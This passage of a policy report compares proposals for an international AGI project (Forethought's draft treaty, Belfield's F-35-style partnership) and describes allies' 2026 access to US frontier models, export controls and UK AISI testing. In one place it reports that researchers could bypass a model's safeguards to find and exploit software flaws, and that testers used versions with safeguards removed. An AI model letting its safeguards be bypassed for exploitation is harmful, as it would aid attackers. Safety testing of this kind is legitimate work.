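The organisation would own all intellectual property from its work, including the models. Forethought lists three benefits for member countries beyond those for outsiders in good standing: profits in proportion to investment, influence over decisions, and the right to buy advanced chips, which it defines as Nvidia H100s or better.

Outsiders in good standing would also get a fraction of the profits and could trade in products developed by AI. They could buy hosted access to models the organisation chose to open to them. Members could buy hosted access too, so an ally that invested billions would still use the models as a paying customer on the organisation's servers. The draft does not promise members a lower price or more capable models than it offers other customers.

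The draft lists no licence to the weights, the code or the training methods, and has no equivalent of Article 17. A similar clause would have let members use training methods developed under the project's contracts, at least for a fair price. Without one, the knowledge would build up in the companies doing the work, probably mostly in the United States. Whether to let companies have the intellectual property would be one of the organisation's major decisions.

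Forethought's 2025 paper suggested a small group of founding members with "full technological access" and a larger group with less access. The 2026 draft has founding members but does not give them full access.

Members would also give up the right to train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the organisation approved and could check that the model would not be able to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. So an ally could buy chips but not freely use them to build a rival to the project's best model. ITER's members, by contrast, are free to build their own tokamaks, and several do.

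### The vote on releasing weights

The United States could decide most matters alone with its 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds. Those decisions include when to deploy a model, what values and limits to give it, and when to release its weights.

If all the equity counted, a two-thirds vote would require 66.7 per cent. The United States, with 52 per cent, would need another 14.7 points, and the other founders together have 15. If one of those founders with an average share refused, the rest could not supply the 14.7 points without help from later members. But no release could pass without the United States, because all the other members together would have only 48 per cent.

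Company shares would carry no votes, so the calculation depends on whether the two-thirds requirement counts them. Suppose companies bought the entire 23 per cent that was for sale. If the organisation required two-thirds of all equity, the United States would still need another 14.7 percentage points, but fewer voters could supply them. If it required two-thirds of voting shares only, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could release the weights without any other member's support.

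The same problem could arise on the first day. The organisation would sell the 23 per cent in stages, and the draft does not clearly give votes to countries that hold only reserved shares. If only the founders' shares counted at first, the United States would have 52 votes out of 67, or nearly 78 per cent. A real treaty would have to define the two-thirds threshold as a share of all equity, or cap the American vote as Intelsat did in 1971.

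Forethought's summary and its draft treaty also differ on how major decisions are made. The summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, so the United States would need five other founders however much equity it controlled. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the treaty, the United States could release weights against the wishes of every other founder if countries that joined later had bought at least 14.7 per cent of the equity and voted with it.

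The summary's version is much better for smaller founders. It gives New Zealand's consent the same weight as Germany's, and the United States could not bypass the smaller founders by finding richer partners.

### Weights divided among the founders

Forethought also proposes that, if feasible, the organisation encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part. Nobody could unlock the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists and running the model for itself.

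Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a footnoted copy of the proposal, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard cryptographic method. In a simple version, the secret is the point where a line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7, someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x, gives one country the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16), and then destroys the original. Any two countries can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One country alone cannot, because a line through (1, 10) could cross the axis anywhere.

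To require six countries, the method uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems also use a form of arithmetic in which five points give no information about the key. Each part is about as large as the secret it protects, so the organisation would probably divide a short key this way rather than the weights themselves.

Suppose the Netherlands holds one of nine parts, and six are needed to unlock the weights. With its part alone, it cannot run the model, study it or adapt it to Dutch needs. It also cannot stop the others alone, because any six of the remaining eight can unlock the weights without it. It can block them only if at least three other founders also refuse. To use the model, it would have to buy hosted access or persuade at least five other founders to unlock the weights and let it have a copy.

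Each founder counts equally for unlocking, so the United States would have no veto over it. Six of its eight partners could combine their parts without the United States, even though they could never win a vote to release the weights. That protects allies against the United States but would make an American government less likely to agree.

The safeguard would also weaken once a model was in use. A server normally has to decrypt weights to run them, so whoever controlled the building might be able to copy them. Forethought would therefore put half the project's computing power outside the United States and give leaders of every founding member kill switches for the data centres. The author concedes that the United States might well refuse. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

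### Why the author favours it, and how firmly

Forethought's proposal has two main aims. The project should be the only developer of AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it, and no single country should control the result. According to the proposal, the American majority is unfair to most of the world, but the United States would refuse anything less because it already leads in AI and would probably dominate without an international project.

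The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also put pressure on it by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or start their own project. By joining, allies would avoid being shut out of AGI, which is a real benefit if the alternative is an American project with no partners. But they would be agreeing not to build their own leading models in return for profits and votes, and an American government determined to break the treaty might withhold the profits or ignore the votes.

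Forethought's draft is meant to be temporary. Members would have to negotiate permanent terms within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Intelsat's members benefited from a similar promise because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. AGI might increase the American lead instead. Forethought acknowledged in its 2025 paper that this would make the United States less willing to give up influence later. Allies would do better to secure the rights they wanted before the project started.

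The author is tentative about the whole idea and worries mainly that the arrangement would be unusual, that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions, and that one project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. In a footnote, the author reports becoming more hesitant since first writing the proposal. The author now thinks that an extremely rapid acceleration driven by AI improving its own software is less likely, and that ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems do what people intend. Forethought published most of the series as work in progress on a line of research that it doesn't plan to continue (*The International AGI Project Series*, 2026).

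### Would a multinational project leak?

Including more countries gives spies more people, offices and data centres to target. Forethought lists this as one disadvantage compared with a purely American project. The wartime atomic project supports this concern to some extent, since two of the Soviet spies who worked on it had joined through Britain.

Part of Forethought's reply is to keep the group small. The 2025 paper argued that a project limited to the Five Eyes would have fewer problems with trust and information sharing, because those countries already exchange secrets. But the 2026 proposal adds four founders from outside the Five Eyes, so this argument covers only five of the nine. The author also calls for very strong security and hopes that sharing some of the profits with outsiders would give them less reason to steal the model.

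Dividing the key helps more directly. A spy who stole the Dutch part would need five others to use it. And if the Netherlands had only hosted access and its part of the key, its officials could not leak the weights or the training methods, because they would not have them. This protection would be weaker if allies got the full technological access that Forethought suggested in 2025. An allied laboratory that could study the weights and reproduce the training would need to be as secure as the one in the United States.

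## The F-35 fighter and the proposal for an AGI partnership modelled on it

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that eight allied countries helped pay to develop. Countries that paid more had more influence over the aircraft, but the United States refused to share the source code with any of them, even Britain, which had paid the most. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has proposed a US-led AI partnership along similar lines. Allies would either use the partnership's models on its servers or hold copies of the weights under supervision.

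### What the partners paid

Each ally joined the F-35's main development phase at one of three levels, depending on its contribution. The figures below come from GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the US government's auditors:

| Country | Level | Payment ($ million) | Share of development cost | Aircraft it planned to buy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | – | 28,565 | 86.3% | 2,443 |
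| Britain | I | 2,056 | 6.2% | 150 |
| Italy | II | 1,028 | 3.1% | 131 |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 2.4% | 85 |
| Turkey | III | 175 | 0.5% | 100 |
| Australia | III | 144 | 0.4% | 100 |
| Norway | III | 122 | 0.4% | 48 |
| Denmark | III | 110 | 0.3% | 48 |
| Canada | III | 100 | 0.3% | 60 |

The Pentagon had wanted Britain to pay 10 per cent. Britain did not have the money, so the Pentagon accepted less in return for concessions on selling the aircraft to other countries and disposing of project equipment. It then lowered its targets for the other partners in proportion.

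The partners did not have to share cost increases. The estimate for this phase rose from $21.2 billion in 1996 to $33.1 billion in 2003, and the United States paid the difference. Britain's $2 billion would have been almost 10 per cent of the original estimate.

### What each level bought

Britain got ten posts in the programme office, some of them senior. It helped set the aircraft's requirements, which therefore included British military needs, and took part in choosing the main contractor, Lockheed Martin. A Level III country got one post and no direct vote on requirements. Partners at every level had places on management bodies and would receive their aircraft before later foreign customers.

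Access to information was more equal than influence. Partners' staff could see most of the programme's unclassified documents, whatever their country had paid. Some documents were only for Americans, and others were only for the team working on a particular subject. Britain could put people on more of these teams than Canada could, so it probably saw more.

US export controls applied to all the partners. The previous phase had needed more than 400 export authorisations, and officials expected the current one to need over 1,000. One partner told GAO that some of its companies could not bid for work because getting a licence would have taken too long. The United States also promised partners an aircraft as similar to its own as its rules on disclosing military secrets allowed, which meant it could give them a less capable version.

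Partners had no guaranteed share of the manufacturing, and their companies had to compete for contracts, although Lockheed Martin promised at least one foreign contractor specific work. GAO later found that companies in partner countries had won 25.8 per cent of development subcontracts by value, worth about $3.6 billion. Their governments had paid 13.7 per cent of the development cost, about $4.5 billion. The partners as a group therefore did well from open competition, but a country with a weak aerospace industry could have paid its share and won little. ITER avoids that risk by assigning components to each member in advance.

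### The source code dispute

Programmers write software as source code, which they can read and change, and then convert it into computer instructions that are very hard for people to follow. A country that receives only the converted version can fly the aircraft, but it will struggle to add a new weapon or check the software for hidden controls.

By 2003 several partners had said they needed technical data to maintain the aircraft themselves. The dispute escalated in March 2006, when Lord Drayson, Britain's defence procurement minister, told members of Congress in Washington that without the technology "we will not be able to purchase these aircraft". The Washington Times (2006) reported that without full access to the software, the aircraft would remain under American control and could be "switched off" without warning. Australian officials also refused to join the next phase without the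 technology they needed, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*.

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced a settlement on 26 May. They agreed in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Bush and Prime Minister Blair* (2006) that Britain would be able to "operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft and would keep "operational sovereignty" over it. They did not mention source code and said they were still working out the details. US officials said Britain would be able to make its own adaptations to the aircraft, according to Space Daily's *Bush Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006).

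British MPs still wanted firm guarantees. In December the House of Commons Defence Committee urged the government not to sign the next agreement without them. If none came by the end of the year, the committee wanted most of the effort and money to go into an alternative aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that Britain had spent £560 million on the F-35 by that March.

Drayson signed on 12 December 2006, saying he had received "the necessary assurances from the US on technology transfer" (*Lord Drayson signs joint strike fighter deal*, 2006). He defined operational sovereignty as the ability to operate, maintain, repair and upgrade the British fleet and certify it as safe to fly, according to *UK says share JSF tech or no deal*, a trade press report copied to the HarpGamer forum.

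In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the F-35 programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would get the source code. "That includes everybody," he said (Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues, 2010, *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*). The British defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident it would get what it needed later.

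It is hard to say whether the United States broke its promise. Moore and colleagues wrote that it had reopened a dispute settled in 2006, and Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* noted reports that it was backtracking. But Bush and Blair had announced what Britain would be able to do, without listing what it would receive. If American programmers make an upgrade that Britain asks for, Britain has in a sense upgraded its aircraft. That is much less than US officials had described in May, when they said Britain would be free to make its own adaptations.

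### Updates from Florida, and Israel's exception

The United States offered partners a software service in place of the source code. A central facility would update the software and send new versions to every country flying the F-35. The Aviationist's *F-35 JSF not an open source platform* (2009) gives Eglin Air Force Base in Florida as the likely site. Partners could ask for changes but would depend on the facility to make them.

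Mission data files, which are separate from the source code, describe the radars, missiles and aircraft that an F-35 might meet, so that it can recognise them. A country can update these files without the source code. Britain and Australia prepare mission data at a joint laboratory, but that laboratory is also at Eglin.

Israel was not one of the eight partners, but in 2003 it planned to join under a looser arrangement, with limited information and no staff in the programme office. According to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2009), Israel threatened not to buy the F-35 if it could not have the source code. It was refused, like everyone else, but still chose the aircraft in October 2010 (Lockheed Martin, 2011).

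Israel did win a different kind of exception. It has added some of its own electronics and weapons to its version, the F-35I, apparently without receiving the source code. Israel is outside the three levels, yet it got a freedom that most paying partners lack, so negotiations with Washington did not depend only on payment.

### How independent the partners are now

Partners own and fly their aircraft but still depend on a US-led programme for new software. Nothing public suggests that the United States has released the source code since 2009.

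Britain's special status has also lost much of its value. In evidence published by UK Parliament, defence analyst Justin Bronk told MPs that the status applied to the development phase, which is now complete. Another witness said that Britain had 38 of the about 2,000 staff in the programme office and called them its best route for influence. The witness added that every aircraft delivered in 2024 was late, by an average of 238 days. Even the US government had difficulty holding the programme to account, and Britain could hardly expect to do better.

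Turkey lost much more when the United States removed it from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defence missiles. Congress then restricted funding for deliveries to Turkey and set aside money to convert Turkey's aircraft for the US Air Force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program*. Congress also paid to find other suppliers for the parts Turkey made. Turkey had contributed $175 million to development and planned to buy 100 aircraft. ITER's members, by contrast, cannot expel one another, and those that leave keep their licences.

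### Belfield's partnership

Belfield calls his proposal a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI". The United States, its allies and leading companies would together build very large computing clusters and train the most advanced models, up to and including AGI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which Belfield co-authored, had already discussed a joint AI project as one of several policy options.

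The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries. Unlike Forethought's plan, this one includes Taiwan from the start. Belfield would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage unacceptable.

He rejects ITER as the main model for the same reason. ITER is mainly a scientific project with little military use, so rivals can work on it together. Advanced AI has far more military value, and governments will guard it more closely. He therefore prefers the F-35, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors while keeping its adversaries out.

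The F-35 is the better guide to how the United States would behave, though it is less encouraging for allies. It is a weaker precedent on cost. Belfield puts the aircraft's initial research and development at $400 billion, similar to his estimate for a huge AI cluster, but GAO put the main development phase at $33.1 billion. Belfield's figure probably includes buying the aircraft. The F-35's partners together contributed $4.5 billion to development, so the programme does not show that allies would put tens or hundreds of billions into an AI project that the United States controlled.

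Belfield would start with a pilot project. The governments would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one leading model. If that went well, they would pay for a larger cluster and another model, perhaps every year or two. Later, chipmakers might sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership. Companies outside it could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models.

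### Hosted access or a supervised copy

Belfield describes two ways allies could use a finished model. In the first, the central project would host the model for users in every participating country. The weights would stay in one place, making them easier to protect.

Under the second arrangement, the project would send the weights securely to a licensed body in each country, either a company or a public agency. That body could adapt the model to local needs and host it for users in that country. A licensed body in Japan, for example, might adapt it for Japanese hospitals and run it on servers in Japan. The project could also sell or transfer its older chips to these bodies.

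Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors check that nobody diverts the fuel to make weapons. Inspectors of AI models would similarly check that nobody copied the weights or gave a model dangerous abilities through further training. He suggests that a new international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could carry out these checks.

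The second option is much better for allies, but the licensed body would hold the weights subject to conditions. Neither option includes the training methods, so an ally would still depend on the project for the next model.

### The United States would decide

Belfield considers several voting systems, including giving each country one vote and weighting votes by contribution. He doubts that the United States would accept any of them, because it could be outvoted or the project could become deadlocked. He expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the allies and companies.

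The allies' influence would come mainly from the terms they agreed before joining and from their freedom to leave. They might also threaten to put their chips, researchers and energy into a rival project. Belfield admits this threat is not very strong, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States to defend them against China.

Britain's experience shows how much the timing of a threat matters. Before it signed in December 2006, Britain could credibly threaten to leave the F-35 programme. By 2009 it was planning its new aircraft carriers around the F-35, which made it harder to leave. An ally that had given an AGI project its money, researchers and chips would also find it hard to leave.

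Belfield expects the United States to have the greatest access to the partnership's models and to benefit most from them. He concedes that an American government might not want to share at all. His proposal gives allies less formal power than Forethought's, since they would have no votes on releasing model weights, but it offers them a clearer route to obtaining a copy of the weights.

### The security risk

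Belfield ranks an allied project as less secure than a purely American government project but more secure than one run by a private company. He takes the example of Klaus Fuchs seriously, but points out that several of the other Soviet atomic spies were American.

His answer is to keep the clusters in the United States and have the American national security community run their security. Staff would go through intrusive vetting and might work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. He admits this could slow research and drive away talented people. It could also exclude some foreign researchers, because many secure facilities admit only citizens.

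These measures fit hosted access much better than transferred weights. If ten allies each held a copy, an attacker would need to breach only one site, and American guards in Texas could not make up for weak security at a data centre in Europe. Belfield makes the transfer conditional on a sufficiently secure system. In 2024 he judged that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone the intelligence service of a major power. The United States could therefore promise allies the weights in principle but delay the transfer for years by saying that the allies' security was not yet good enough.

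### Flying an aircraft and running a model

An AI model's weights are closer to the finished software on board the F-35 than to the aircraft's source code, since whoever has the weights can run the model. The source code is more like the training code and data, although it resembles the weights in being something that allies want and the United States would prefer to keep.

An ally with a copy of the weights would therefore be at least as independent as an F-35 partner. It could use the model without sending its secrets to a foreign server, and keep using it if relations with Washington worsened. It could also change the model's behaviour through further training, whereas Britain cannot easily rewrite the software on its F-35s.

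An ally with only hosted access would be worse off than an F-35 partner. It could still use the model for a lot, such as writing software, analysing intelligence or designing drugs. But the provider could read its requests unless technical safeguards prevented this, and could cut the ally off at once. If the United States stopped supporting Britain's F-35s, they would become harder to maintain and less effective over time, but they would still be at British bases. The fear in 2006 that Americans could switch off the aircraft was disputed, but the provider of a hosted model could certainly switch off an ally's access.

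The United States also has a stronger reason to withhold model weights than to withhold aircraft. Buying F-35s does not enable Norway to build more of them, but an ally with the weights could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed. A spy who stole the weights would have the whole model, whereas a stolen fighter would take years to imitate.

Even a copy of the weights would lose value quickly, because a leading AI model may be out of date within a year, whereas an F-35 can serve for decades. An ally that secured one set of weights would soon need the next. The F-35's partners had to negotiate a new agreement for each phase, and taking part in one phase did not guarantee a place in another. On similar terms, an ally could help pay for the early models and then be excluded as the project approached AGI.

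An ally joining such a partnership would therefore need more than a promise of "operational sovereignty". The agreement would have to specify whether the ally gets the weights, whose territory they will be on, what changes it may make, whether it will receive later models, and what happens to its copy if the two governments fall out. Britain left open too many of the equivalent questions about the F-35 in 2006, when it could still realistically have refused to sign.

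## What allied governments can obtain from frontier AI developers now

Allied governments can buy hosted access to most leading American AI models, and Britain often tests new ones before their public release. A few approved organisations get versions with fewer safeguards, but in 2026 these versions went mainly to American organisations. There seems to be no public case of an ally receiving a leading model's private weights or the methods used to train it.

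The F-35's partners at least had signed agreements with the US government. Allies that use American AI models are customers or testers, so they depend on the developer's consent and, increasingly, on the US government's.

### Hosted use

The British government was already an OpenAI customer when it signed a partnership with the company in July 2025. ChatGPT ran several of the tools in the government's assistant for civil servants, and another OpenAI model sorted responses to public consultations, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government signs partnership with OpenAI*. The partnership covered further use in defence, education and justice, joint security research and possible investment in British data centres. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would give Britain "agency" over the technology. But having a data centre in Britain does not by itself give the government a copy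 of the models it runs.

Allies found out in June 2026 how quickly they could lose hosted access. Anthropic had just released two versions of its strongest model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, for approved organisations. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either version. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

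Officials had heard that researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

The department lifted the order on 30 June, and foreign users got Fable back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the US government on releasing these two models and future ones, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). The order had made no exception for allies, so a hospital in Canada needed the same permission as a company in a hostile country.

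The interruption was short and Anthropic's other models kept working, but it strengthened the case in Europe for relying less on American providers. According to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026), the EU had recently proposed a law meant to keep its access to strategically important AI from depending on foreign governments.

### Early access for testing

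The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Its access depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. A developer that declines to submit a model is therefore not breaking the kind of promise that ITER's members made to one another.

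AISI's access varied a good deal during 2026:

| Model | Developer | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April | Anthropic | Tested it and published results that month |
| GPT-6 Astra, released from September | OpenAI | Tested it before public release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September | Anthropic | No access before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released in September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Reportedly had to wait for US testing |
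| GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late 2026 | OpenAI | Tested a version from before release |

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had given the model to similar American organisations, and that this was the first time it had left AISI out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model at its release. Britain was therefore treated no worse than any other ally, but its long record of testing Anthropic's models did not earn it an exception.

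Later in September, the White House reportedly asked both companies to hold back their next models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing a Politico report based on unnamed sources. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and described it as the policy for every new frontier model.

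A request that AISI test models after US officials do is milder than a ban. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release is consistent with such a request if US officials had tested the model first. But if they finish only a day or two before a launch, AISI has no time to find a problem that the developer could still fix. British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw Anthropic's earlier decision as part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

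Access had not ended, however. By December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The OpenAI models in that test lacked the public versions' safeguards against cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). AISI had also tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the same network without those safeguards. Testers want these versions because they learn little about whether a model can attack a network if it refuses to try.

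AISI was able to publish success rates, running times and costs for GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the model's release, and it said the models could probably do more than it had reported. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister had seen the results before publication. Britain therefore got an early warning that it could use in its defence planning, which is valuable even without a copy of the model.

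Nothing public suggests that AISI held the weights of Mythos Preview or either version of Astra. It would not have needed them, because a developer can turn off a model's safeguards on its own servers and let testers send requests to it there. AISI also reported how many tokens its runs used. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which providers charge for hosted use, so this is consistent with hosted access but doesn't prove it. With hosted access, AISI would keep its test results when access ended but could no longer study the model.

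### Versions with fewer safeguards

Organisations that defend banks, power grids and hospitals want models that search for software flaws without refusing. The same models can help attackers, so developers give them only to approved users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 companies and other organisations under its Project Glasswing programme.

When Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, White House officials objected on security grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing the US government's own use. So even allied organisations that Washington trusts might be refused a model, partly because Washington wants the computing power.

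The US government took a more direct role after its June order. On 26 June, four days before lifting the order, it cleared more than 100 American companies and institutions, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). A British engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but one at a bank in London still needed a licence.

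John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that even Americans did not know how the government had chosen the organisations. An allied bank hoping to join the list would have had little idea what to offer or whom to persuade.

After the order ended, Anthropic planned to work with US officials to extend Mythos 5 to more American and overseas partners in Glasswing, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. But if Anthropic's statement to AISI was accurate, no foreign partner had Mythos 5.1 when it was released in September. So an ally could be admitted to the programme and still have to wait for Anthropic's newest model. Allied banks and infrastructure operators that asked for Mythos and were refused are harder to identify, since few would want to announce it.

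OpenAI has released its models differently. In June, at the US government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and shared the partners' details with officials. In September GPT-6 Astra went first to some cybersecurity customers and then to other paying users, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI requires a further security review before giving customers wider access to riskier cyber functions. A power company in an allied country could buy ordinary access to the two Astra models, but would need OpenAI's approval for the functions most useful to its security team.

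There are fair reasons to keep such lists short. A model that can find unknown flaws in banking software would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal who broke into one approved user's account, and every extra organisation adds accounts to protect. In April Anthropic was already investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos.

The opposing argument is that defenders need the best tools at least as much as attackers do. During the June shutdown, 42 security specialists and executives signed an open letter calling the controls a unilateral disarmament of Western cyber defenders, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They argued that other models, including a Chinese one that anyone could download, had comparable abilities. If they were right, withholding Mythos from allied banks left them worse protected and did little to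 stop attackers.

### Closed weights and training methods

Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the leading models, their weights and their training data stay in the United States, while companies sell the models' capabilities worldwide through the cloud. Cloud companies may also run some American models in data centres abroad. The weights are then on foreign soil, but the provider still controls them and the local government can't access them.

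The accounts of AISI's tests, Project Glasswing and Britain's partnership with OpenAI mention no transfer of weights or training methods to an allied government. This is weaker evidence than an official denial, because a transfer to an intelligence agency might well be secret and a developer might have shared some code or data in confidence. But if developers normally shared weights with allies, Britain would probably be among the first to receive them, and its public dispute in September was only about whether it could test a model before release.

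Developers have good reason to refuse to share weights or training methods. They can withdraw hosted access from a customer who misuses it, but they cannot recall copied weights. Anyone with the weights can also train away the safeguards. Training methods are more commercially sensitive, because a rival could use them to improve every model it builds. Sending weights to a licensed body in each allied country, as Belfield suggests, would therefore go well beyond current practice.

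Some knowledge of how to train models reaches allies through people who return home after working at American companies. The June order also interrupted this by requiring a licence for Anthropic's foreign employees to use the company's newest models. Those employees regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later.

### US export law on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule that would have let companies in close allied countries receive closed weights fairly easily. Under the text from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2025), sending the weights of the most capable closed models to any country required a licence. But there was an exception for companies with headquarters in 18 places:

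- Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan
- Britain and Norway
- Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden

These companies could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met American security standards and was not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS would normally refuse a licence to companies based anywhere else. Only 10 of the 27 EU countries were on the list, so a German company could have received a leading American model, while a Polish one probably could not.

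The rule also covered weights produced abroad with advanced chips subject to US controls. If a French company had used such chips to train a model above the threshold, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to a company in Poland, even though both countries are in the EU.

The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). In January 2025, BIS thought no existing model had reached it but expected some to do so soon. The control did not apply to published weights, or to closed models trained with less computing than would be needed to match the best published model, so each strong open model would have freed some closed models from control. A model's architecture (how its weights fit together) and supporting code were not necessarily covered either.

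The rule would have removed a legal obstacle for allies without giving them any right to the weights. Anthropic could have sent a model to a British company under the exception, but it would not have had to. ITER's treaty, by contrast, requires members to license certain inventions unless their export laws forbid it.

The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026 and abolished the January 2025 licence requirement for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The list of allies that could receive weights without a licence therefore no longer applies either. The new rule deals mainly with advanced chips, especially Chinese companies' use of distant data centres.

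The government can still act against a single company, as its letter to Anthropic in June showed. According to Mondaq's 2026 analysis, by lawyers at Mayer Brown, it was new for the department to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item and remote use of the model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software on someone else's server was not an export if no code or technology was transferred.

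The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

The lawyers also noted that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bill had still not become law when BIS issued the November rule, in which it again claimed some control over remote use, this time of chips.

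The courts may eventually limit these powers, but the order of June 2026 took effect before any court had ruled on it. For now, an ally planning to rely on an American model has to assume that the US government could restrict even hosted access by sending the developer a letter.

### Open-weight models

Governments can get the weights of some very capable models without US permission, because the developers publish them for anyone to download. The best known of these open-weight models include China's DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

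Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The security specialists who signed the June letter also said Chinese open models were only months behind, but they were arguing for an end to the controls and did not present this as a measurement.

If the four-month estimate is about right, an ally that wants a secure copy of a good model would often do better to download an open one than to spend years negotiating for closed weights. The ally would be as independent as with any other copy of weights, and could train the model further on Dutch law or Japanese medical records, for example. Open models also often need much less hardware than the largest closed ones.

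Four months could still matter a lot in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded in AISI's December test, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June, failed every time. A bank defending itself with a slightly older model might miss flaws that an attacker could find with a newer one. An average lag is also a poor guide to particular tasks, since an open model may match the best closed ones at writing code but be further behind on another task.

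An ally that depends on Chinese developers could keep using the models it has already downloaded, but the developers could stop publishing new ones. The ally would also have to test each model for hidden weaknesses, which is difficult because nobody can tell how a model will behave in every situation by reading the billions of numbers that make it up.

Published weights do not reveal how to make the next model. The download does not include the training data, the code used to select and clean it, or the settings the developers tried and abandoned. Nobody can recover all of this from the weights, because training blends the effects of enormous amounts of data into the same numbers.

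Some developers publish papers describing part of their methods, and a skilled team can learn from those and from experimenting with the weights. A Dutch laboratory might use both to make a better Dutch version of a Chinese model. It would still need its own training methods and far more computing power to train a competitor from scratch.

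## ITER's rules applied to weights, training methods and know-how

Under ITER's rules, a country that paid 9 per cent of an AGI project could claim a free licence to use the project's weights and documented training methods in publicly funded AI research. It would have a much weaker claim to the models and code that companies brought with them, and no claim to their engineers' unwritten skill. It might not receive a copy of the weights, because the IP Annex gives members licences but doesn't clearly require anyone to hand over the weights themselves.

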